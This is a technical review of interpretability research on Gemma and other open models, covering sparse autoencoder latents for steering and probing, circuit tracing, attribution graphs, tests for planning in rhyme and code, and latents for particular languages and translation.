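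Latent 9508 in layer 8 detects the word "primary" but doesn't produce it. Its five most promoted tokens are all spellings of "primary". Its input score is 0.822, so it fires mainly on that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. When steered with it at moderate strength, Gemma completed "She saw a" as a sentence about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school" over and over. The latent seems to pass later layers the information that the previous word was "primary", which in ordinary text is often followed by "school". Anyone who used the latent to make Gemma write "primary" because of its label would conclude that steering had failed.

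Latent 8827 in layer 22 is the opposite case. It promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.808, but its input score is 0, so it fires on other words. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. The few latents that scored high on both often made the model write a word that goes with the promoted one. For example, a latent for "contact" in layer 18 of the 2B model produced sentences full of "lenses".

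Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the promoted tokens. This result is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes those tokens. For a more independent test, Arad and colleagues took AxBench's pairs of labels and latents for Gemma 2 9B and dropped those whose latent had a low output score.

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
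|---|---|---|
| All, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as twofold to threefold, but they are comparing against the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own rerun of the baseline, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. Most of the gain at layer 31 came before any selection. They suggest that this earlier gain arose because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable, and neither would be evidence about the latents.

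The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Arad and colleagues dropped concepts whose latents had low output scores, but took the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting from the original paper, which averaged over every concept. If the dropped concepts were harder for all methods, the latents' relative position would look better than it is. Someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept can't drop it, and benefits from the output score only if the dictionary contains another latent for that concept. Arad and colleagues also claim to reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's performance at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, it would be 87%.

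Even so, the distinction between detecting and producing explains why steering in AxBench did not improve when Wu and colleagues chose better detectors, as shown in the last row of their table. If the two roles are largely separate, there is no reason to expect better detectors to help with steering.

### Labels based on effects

Another remedy for labels that describe only what makes a latent fire is to describe the latent by its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. One applies the logit lens, a single matrix multiplication, to the latent's direction and gives the resulting tokens to a language model. The other amplifies the latent on 32 random passages and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

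In one of their examples, a latent fires on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the latent contributes to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested each description against both the latent's inputs and its effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written while the model was steered with the latent and two written while it was steered with random other latents, and had to match the description to the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

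On Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries, the usual labels passed the output test about 49% of the time, compared with about 57% for logit lens descriptions and 55% for amplification-based ones. The usual labels did better on the input test. Descriptions that combined input and output evidence did best overall, by 6 to 10 percentage points on Gemma 2. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* labels also combine the two.

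The effect-based descriptions also helped Gur-Arieh and colleagues find text that activates some Gemma 2 latents that had appeared dead, meaning no known input activated them. But even the best descriptions failed the output test for many latents. Better descriptions can help a researcher choose which latents to steer with, but they can't improve a latent that has little effect on the output.

### Probes on 113 datasets

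Steering is a demanding test, because a latent could represent a concept faithfully and still be a poor way to control what the model writes. Probing requires only that the latents contain the information in a convenient form. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected dictionaries to help most when training data was scarce or unreliable. With only a dozen examples, a probe trained on thousands of raw activations can easily fit a chance pattern in the sample, and a probe trained on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

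They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on matters such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they ranked latents by the difference between their average values on the two classes,

$$\left|\,\bar{z}_{j}^{\,yes} - \bar{z}_{j}^{\,no}\right|$$

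and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. The competition was five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's set of methods (a "quiver of arrows") improved results. For each set, they picked the best method on validation data and only then measured its performance on test data. Comparing many SAE probes with one baseline on the test data would have favoured the SAE probes. Even if 20 of them were all slightly worse than the baseline, one would probably look better by chance.

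With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. They then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure now picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets at a time, but average performance still did not improve. Mislabelled data would have made the validation set unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression while flipping up to half the training labels. Logistic regression did better on average.

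It also did better on eight datasets in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for example by being in another language. This was surprising, because a latent for a concept should work wherever the concept occurs. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the dictionary-based probe used eight latents, including one labelled as mentions of living rooms and another labelled as objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024, so fixing the weakness that the labels had revealed produced only a small gain.

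One apparent advantage lasted longer. A property may show up anywhere in a passage, so Kantamneni and colleagues also built SAE probes that pooled latent values from all the tokens, and these at first did better than ordinary probes on the last token. But the two kinds of probe were not using the same information. A complaint in the middle of a review may activate a latent strongly at that point and leave little trace at the end. When they gave the ordinary probe a way to weight all the tokens,

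$$\bar{x} = \sum_t a_t\,x_t, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

with the weights *a*<sub>t</sub> learned from the data, most of the advantage went away. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, an earlier positive result for SAE classifiers on Gemma had also relied on a last-token baseline, although they caution that other differences between the studies may matter as well.

Dictionaries had also looked useful for spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled data. In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods that used no dictionary. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope, so bias against SAEs is an unlikely explanation for the result.

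### Google DeepMind lowers the priority of SAEs

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results of its own. It had tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes on a small number of dictionary latents could match them on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training dictionaries on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

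The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority but keep using dictionaries as one tool among several. A linear probe takes little compute to train and run, which matters for a monitor that has to process every request. The company continued to invest in dictionaries and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

### Rematches in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, the most direct reply to AxBench since then, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. A latent was a candidate for a tag if it fired on a large enough share of a post's tokens when the post had that tag, and seldom did so otherwise. The matching score penalised false alarms heavily. From the candidates with at least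 50 tagged posts and a high enough output score, they kept the 50 best matches.

On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, latents chosen this way scored far higher than those in the original benchmark. They came close to the published LoRA score for several forums, but prompting was still better.

As in Arad and colleagues' study, the comparison with LoRA is uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia labels, and compared it with latents for popular topics that a dictionary was likely to have learned well. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original labels, which suggests that the topics were easier. The comparison with prompting is fairer, because they ran both methods on the same topics. The latents scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept, so most of prompting's remaining lead must have come from fluency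 or from following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each latent and describe this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they too chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen set latents to fixed values, while AxBench's main results came from adding the decoder direction. This difference is unlikely to explain the improvement, since fixed values averaged 0.088 in AxBench, compared with 0.165 for addition.

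Their results complicate Arad and colleagues' explanation. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. Arad and colleagues had concluded that the text on which a latent fires is a poor guide to how well it will steer. That may be truer of latents that fire on single words than of latents for whole topics. A topic latent might also act through later layers to promote words that its own direction doesn't point to, and the output score would miss this effect. The new selection worked at layer 17 of 42, in the half of the model where Arad and colleagues had found output scores near zero.

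Using several latents at once does not reliably solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents on three steering tasks, with Gemma 2 2B among the models. No ranking gave steadily better results as latents were added. Beyond a certain point, extra latents had little effect or worked against the goal.

Simple directions also did better in a comparison outside Gemma. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B into a chosen language, in which difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The best settings for the two used different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

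Some later work has used probing to compare dictionaries with each other. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replaced the encoder with a procedure that adjusts the latent values for each input over many steps, so that overlapping latents can compete to explain the same evidence. On probes with few latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, their dictionary of 524,000 latents matched Gemma Scope dictionaries after about 6 million tokens of training, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope, and later surpassed them. This shows that the released dictionaries can be improved on, but beating Gemma Scope is easier than beating a linear probe on the raw activations.

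### Points of agreement

Nobody in this debate now disputes that prompting is the best way to make Gemma 2 write about a given topic, and both replies to AxBench report this result. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison is a little unfair, since chat training teaches a model to follow prompts, but they concede that this makes no difference to someone who just wants the text.

It is nearly as well established that researchers should start with an ordinary probe when they know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. The evidence covers 113 datasets and several kinds of bad data, and comes from researchers who had good reason to hope for the opposite result. It does not cover the search for concepts that nobody has thought to label, where a probe has no labelled examples to learn from.

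AxBench's critics are also right that its average score for latents understates how well the best ones steer, though by how much is unclear. Labels written from activating text are a poor guide to what a latent does when amplified. None of these studies trained LoRA on the same concepts that remain after selection, so it is unknown whether well-chosen latents really match it. A higher steering score also would not mean that the model ordinarily uses the latent, as Che and Li's tests of the entity latents at natural values showed.

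These studies respond to one another more directly than those in most of the earlier cases. Arad and colleagues reused particular latents from AxBench along with its scoring, and both replies repeated its baseline before disputing its conclusion. But the latents were used as test items, and nobody investigated what any one of them does in Gemma. The closest thing to a finding about the model is that latents in early layers mostly respond to what the text contains, while those in late layers mostly affect what comes next. Arad and colleagues note that earlier studies of individual neurons had already found this.

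## Tracing circuits in Gemma 2 2B

Steering and probing experiments show what individual latents detect or do, but not how one latent activates another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) presented a method for finding these connections. Its circuits consist of latents rather than the attention heads and MLPs that made up earlier circuits for GPT-2 small. The first version of the paper used only Pythia-70M, with dictionaries the team had trained itself. The conference version (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) added Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope.

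### Estimating a latent's effect

Suppose a model reads "The teacher" and has to choose between "is" and "are". Let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure how much a latent matters to this choice, a researcher can copy its value from the prompt "The teachers" and see how far *m* moves:

$$IE = m(x \mid a = a_{patch}) - m(x)$$

Here *a* is the latent's value and *a*<sub>patch</sub> is its value on the other prompt. One such test is easy, but Gemma Scope has about 16,000 latents at each of three sites in 26 layers, or roughly 1.3 million in all. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from the slope of *m*:

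$$\widehat{IE} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{patch} - a)$$

If the latent rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. A single calculation gives the slopes for all the latents. The estimate is poor if the slope changes between the two values, and the simple version underestimated effects in early layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten intermediate points. If the average slope in the example were 0.6, the estimate would be 1.2.

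They treated each dictionary's reconstruction error as another component of the model and estimated its effect the same way. The circuit can therefore show where a dictionary missed something, but not what it missed.

### Subject-verb agreement

Agreement is harder when other words separate the subject from its verb. In "The girl that the teacher sees has", the verb has to agree with "girl", not with the closer "teacher". Marks and colleagues selected the latents with the largest estimated effects on such sentences and replaced everything else with its average value. They measured how much of the model's performance remained:

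$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average value. Across four types of sentence, about 100 components explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M on average, and about 500 explained most of it in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. These tests skipped the first third of each circuit because early latents respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences. The comparison favours the latents, since one error component can contain much more information than one neuron.

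The researchers accepted a faithfulness of only 0.21 to get circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the intervening clause begins and ends, and help carry information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has latents that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track the noun's number.

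Later, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found that removing the residual stream errors from the agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B completely destroyed performance, so the labelled latents can't perform the task alone. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* chose which latents to keep with a trained mask instead of estimated effects, and found smaller circuits for agreement and for detecting errors in computer code. It also used its account of the algorithms to write prompts that made the full model fail in predictable ways, which is a stronger test than labelling latents that fit a familiar grammatical explanation. In Pythia, the agreement latents also passed most of Che and Li's tests at natural values.

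### Removing a gender cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They had trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 latents, judged from the dashboards that 55 were irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those.

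| Classifier, tested on balanced data | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier handles least well among male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Gender accuracy near 50% means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender. The procedure needed no examples of male nurses or female professors, but it needed a person who could recognise which latents were irrelevant.

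*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, Marks and colleagues' method, because a dictionary would do well even if it only had latents for specific tokens, such as "she" or "her". This makes the reported numbers weak evidence that SHIFT would find a subtler cue, though it gives no reason to doubt the numbers themselves.

### From transcoders to an attribution graph

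With transcoders, a researcher can calculate the connections between latents instead of estimating them, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs extended this to complete graphs for single prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt and replace each MLP with its transcoder. Add back the transcoder's error so that the model's output stays the same.
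2. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on this prompt, along with the scale factors that the model uses to normalise its activations, to keep the connections between latents linear.
3. Calculate each direct effect as the earlier latent's value times the overlap between the two latents' directions, including the routes through attention heads.
4. Add up each latent's influence on the output over all routes, and prune the latents with little influence.
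5. Group latents with similar meanings, then change their values in the running model to test the explanation.

The effects in step 3 are exact only while the attention patterns stay fixed. The graph can show that an attention head brought information about Dallas to the end of a sentence, but not why the head attended to Dallas.

In 2025, Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen released circuit-tracer, a free tool that builds these graphs for open models. Neuronpedia displays the graphs and links each latent to its dashboard.

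### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and the prompt never mentions Texas. A model could work out the state and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

An attribution graph can separate these routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas latent fires when its input exceeds 2. A Dallas latent with a value of 6 and an overlap of 0.5 contributes 3.0, and a latent for the word "state" with a value of 4 and an overlap of 0.1 contributes 0.4. The total is 3.4, so the Texas latent fires, mostly because of the Dallas latent. If the Texas latent's overlap with the output "Austin" is 0.5, it adds 1.7 to that word's score. Latents that promote capitals in general raise "Austin" and "Sacramento" equally, so the Texas latent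 puts "Austin" ahead. A direct association would appear as a strong connection from the Dallas latent to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas latent.

Step 5 switches off the Texas latents and switches on those for California. If the answer depends on the state, it should change to Sacramento. Anthropic's researchers got this result in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the circuits for such multi-step questions in Gemma 2 2B as similar to Claude's, even though Claude is much larger. The similarity is useful evidence that more than one model takes the two-step route, though they judged it from the shape of the graphs and did not measure it.

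*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) scored graphs of this kind for Gemma 2 2B on how much of the influence on the output passes through latents instead of errors. The median was 0.66 out of 1 on short prompts, so a typical graph leaves about a third of the influence unexplained, because it passes through errors that nobody can label.

### Looking for a plan in Gemma 2 2B

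In August 2025, Nainani, Watts and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested whether one of the best-known findings about Claude also held for Gemma 2 2B. The finding was that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activates latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents makes it write a different line that ends in "habit".

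Nainani and colleagues used Gemma Scope's ordinary SAEs on MLP outputs, not transcoder graphs. They counted a latent as planning for a future token if it met two conditions:

- The future token is among those that the latent's decoder direction most promotes.
- Subtracting that direction at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the future one, and removes the future token from the output.

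A 100-token prompt has about 42 million combinations of layer, latent and position (the paper's figure of 4.2 million is a mistake). To narrow the search, Nainani and colleagues first found a set of 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that could restore at least 60% of the model's original prediction.

The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latent met both conditions at any word before "habit". The circuit for "habit" contained latents for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". But latents promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step. Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma had improvised the rhyme.

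Their first condition may be too narrow for poetry. A model could settle on a rhyming sound early and choose the word later, and latents for that sound might not promote "habit" strongly enough to meet the condition. The test is therefore better at ruling out an early choice of word than an early choice of rhyme.

They did find some cases of planning in the model's answers to 60 short Python problems that it solves. They also found cases of improvisation, sometimes in the same answer, with one token planned and the next improvised or the reverse. In one problem, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Just before it wrote "digits", a layer 17 latent promoted "sort", which the model used soon afterwards. When they suppressed this latent, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

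Another example is less convincing. For a formula that contains (*n* + 2), they traced the plan for the "2" back to a layer 0 latent at the word "find" in the instructions. The dataset's usual wording is "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", so at "find" the model has not yet read which number it must compute and could hardly have planned the formula. Subtracting a direction there may only disrupt how the model reads the instruction, and the second condition can't distinguish this from removing a plan.

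Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model. The base model did as well on the problems solved by improvisation but worse on those that involved planning. They suggest that instruction tuning refines planning already present in the base model.

### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguished forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin and later write the word because of it. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next anyway.

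Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", in preparation for "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In its graphs, latents for "accountant" activated latents that promoted "an". Setting the "accountant" latents to zero reduced the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. These effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other latents, so they don't come only from an accidental overlap between "accountant" and "an".

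To study rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. Latents for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, the model attended back to these latents and used them to choose a word. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and amplified the latents for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases.

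The steered lines prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. With the last word removed, a model steered toward the new rhyme produced that rhyme about equally often after either line. The models therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning. In a few couplets, however, the larger models had latents that prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night".

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used probes and patching instead of dictionaries, on more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But changing the activation there affected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In that model, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the transfer. The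 other models kept relying on the rhyme word.

| Model and task | Information about a later word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplet | Specific rhyming words | Strong |
| Gemma 2 2B, couplet | No specific word found early | None found |
| Gemma 2 2B, code | Specific tokens in some problems | Present in those problems |
| Qwen3 14B, "a" or "an" | The planned noun | Determines the article |
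| Qwen3 14B, couplets | Rhyming sound | Little |
| Gemma 3 27B, couplets | Rhyme moves to the line break | Not reported |

These results mostly agree. None of the open models clearly plans a whole line around its last word the way Claude did. Hanna and Ameisen successfully steered Qwen3, but Ma and Rui found that the line break has almost no effect in that family. These findings are compatible if the steering worked through the rhyme word, which is also at the end of the first line. The size of the edits may matter too, since Hanna and Ameisen multiplied latents by −3 and 7, while patching copies values that occur naturally.

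The code results for Gemma 2 2B are harder to reconcile with the Qwen3 results. The 2B model seems to plan several tokens ahead in code, while much larger models fail to plan for "an". Hanna and Ameisen expect planning to develop task by task, starting with common and useful cases, and code might be one of these. But the two studies used different models and tests, and nobody has run either test on the other study's tasks.

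### Latents that are nearly neurons

Researchers adopted transcoders partly because single neurons respond to many unrelated things. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. This finding calls into question the latents that usually make up the graphs from circuit-tracer, a tool Piotrowski helped write.

In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the input. Its activation is

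$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where *g*<sub>i</sub> and *u*<sub>i</sub> are the readings and σ is the MLP's own smooth function, which suppresses negative values. Strong positive and negative activations respond to different inputs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test, to those of the same neuron.

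They then built as many as 200 graphs for each model from short prompts. The table shows the percentage of latents that are neuron features when each graph keeps the 25 most influential latents per token.

| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 34% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

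At the stricter threshold, neuron features make up 43% of active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 35% in the second half. The paper's main claim, that these features account for over half of latent activity in late layers, doesn't hold for this model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the neuron features are also the part of a transcoder that best reflects the MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the remaining latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single MLP neuron clearly beat the best single transcoder latent on 87 of the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, and lost on 8.

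Another argument concerns retraining. If a latent reflects something in the model, a transcoder trained from a different random start should find it again. In a TopK transcoder with 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. This result doesn't carry over to the JumpReLU design, which Gemma Scope uses. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 latents were neuron features. Most of the recurring latents were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them.

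Their arithmetic example also supports a weaker conclusion than they draw. They looked for latents involved in the base-10 addition that Feucht and colleagues had traced to 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating 87 such latents cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, a drop they attribute in the main text to the neuron features. According to the appendix, however, ablating only the 63 latents closest to neurons left accuracy at 75.2%. Ablating the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, but the much larger drop from ablating all 87 suggests that they matter in combination with the rest.

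Transcoders still represent some things that neurons don't. For common word pairs such as "social security", the example that most strongly activated the best latent contained the right pair 76% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, while the best neuron's top example almost never did.

If a latent in a published graph closely matches a neuron, another group could test a claim about it with a different transcoder or with none, because a neuron, like an attention head, can be identified without a dictionary. Latents with no such match need more caution, especially in early layers, where most latents in the graphs lack one. For example, someone who wants to rely on a Texas latent in the Dallas graph could check whether it matches a neuron and, if not, whether a second transcoder contains a similar latent.

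Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the percentages for Gemma 2 2B on a release of cross-layer transcoders, in which one latent can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. They did not test the original Gemma Scope transcoders, so the share of neuron features in graphs built from those is unknown.

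## Studies that used a dictionary once: languages, code and medicine

Many other papers use released dictionaries for a practical purpose, such as making a model write in French or finding bugs in software, rather than to explain how a model reaches an answer, as circuit tracing does. Most follow roughly the same procedure. The researchers take a labelled dataset, rank a dictionary's latents by how much their activations differ between labels, and name a few near the top. They then change those latents' values in the running model or train a classifier on them.

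### Latents for particular languages

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that respond to a single language. They ran the same 100 sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope, and through Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. The sentences are translations of one another, so the sets differ mainly in language. The score of latent *s* for language *L* is

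$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where μ is the latent's average value on *L* and γ is its average value on the other nine languages. A latent that averages 30 on Chinese and 1 on every other language scores 29 for Chinese. For most languages, one latent scored far above the rest. The paper's example is latent 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, which responds mainly to Chinese.

The score favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 100 on Chinese and 60 elsewhere would score 40 and outrank the first one, although it is much less specific to Chinese. Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting the directions of a language's top two latents from the residual stream. The model's loss rose much more on text in that language than on other text. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, deleting both French latents raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from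 deleting each one alone. However, the latents aren't all exclusive to one language, since in six layers the second French latent was also among the top two for Spanish.

The latents also respond to context. When a French or Korean noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence, it activated the Spanish latents more, and the latents for its own language less, than it did alone.

To steer from one language to another, Deng and colleagues computed a direction using difference-in-means on the raw activations. They used the dictionary only to choose where to add this direction, which was at tokens where the top two latents for the original language were active. This restriction made it practical to steer at three consecutive layers, which worked badly without it.

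The study compared steering at three layers, using the switch, against steering at one layer without it, across nine languages and three models. The first method produced the intended language more often in 21 of the 27 cases and did less damage to predictions in other languages in 25. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate for Spanish rose from 92.1% to 95.8%, but the rate for Chinese fell from 84.7% to 71.9%. The study did not test a switch based on an ordinary language identifier, so the improvement may not require the dictionary.

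### A second search for language latents

Two months later, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same two Gemma models. It doesn't cite Deng and colleagues, perhaps because the papers appeared so close together. For each of four languages, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of translated sentences and ranked latents by the difference between their average values on that language and on English. At each layer they tried the top three latents one at a time, raising the latent's value by that difference, and reported the best result.

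They tested this on 500 English prompts and compared it with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, instructed with "Please generate in" followed by the language. A language identifier checked the output's language, and a second model scored how similar the output was in meaning to the prompt.

| Measure | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, steering | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
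| Right language, prompting | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity, steering | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity, prompting | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |

Steering looks much better than prompting at producing the right language, but it had several latents and many layers to choose from, while prompting had one wording. The similarity scores also hide a weakness of steering because they count outputs in the wrong language as zero. Dividing each score by the success rate gives the average similarity to the prompt among successful outputs, which is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting. Prompting's higher similarity may be partly because a chat model sometimes translates the prompt itself.

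The main text refers to latents by language and gives no index numbers, so another group can't easily check whether latent 13788 was among them. It does identify head 12 in layer 29 of Gemma 2 9B, which contributed more than any other attention head to the latents for all four languages. Chou and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, but anyone can test the head without a dictionary.

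Later studies ran new searches or trained new dictionaries. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B with Gemma Scope 2, where index numbers from Gemma 2 don't apply, and selected three language latents using 500 sets of parallel sentences. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained multilingual dictionaries and compared them with the public ones. It found that Llama Scope separates languages only weakly at every depth and steers poorly. Deng and colleagues got good results on Llama, but they steered with raw activations and needed the latents only to recognise the original language.

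### A latent that starts a translation

Of the multilingual studies, *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to retesting an earlier claim. *Finding the translation switch* (Xinwei Wu and others, 2026) had reported that a few Gemma 2 latents help the model begin translating. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* repeated the search on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the original code and thresholds. The original study had used English instructions and English source text. The new study added three other settings, including one without any English, and kept only latents that the search selected in all four.

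Twenty-two latents qualified. The team then doubled each latent's value or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, and scored 862 translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Only latent 5717 at layer 10 had the expected effect in every setting. The others had small or inconsistent effects, or made translations worse. For English to Chinese, doubling latent 5717 raised the score from 63.3 to 67.9, and setting it to zero lowered it to 57.5. The effects were in the same directions for all 23 combinations of languages.

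The latent seems to affect whether Gemma translates at all. The unmodified model failed to translate in 35.6% of the English-to-Chinese cases, for example by commenting on the text instead. Doubling the latent reduced the failure rate to 21.9%, and removing the latent raised it to 52.9%. Doubling had little effect on summarising or finding names in text, so the latent doesn't simply improve the model's work in other languages.

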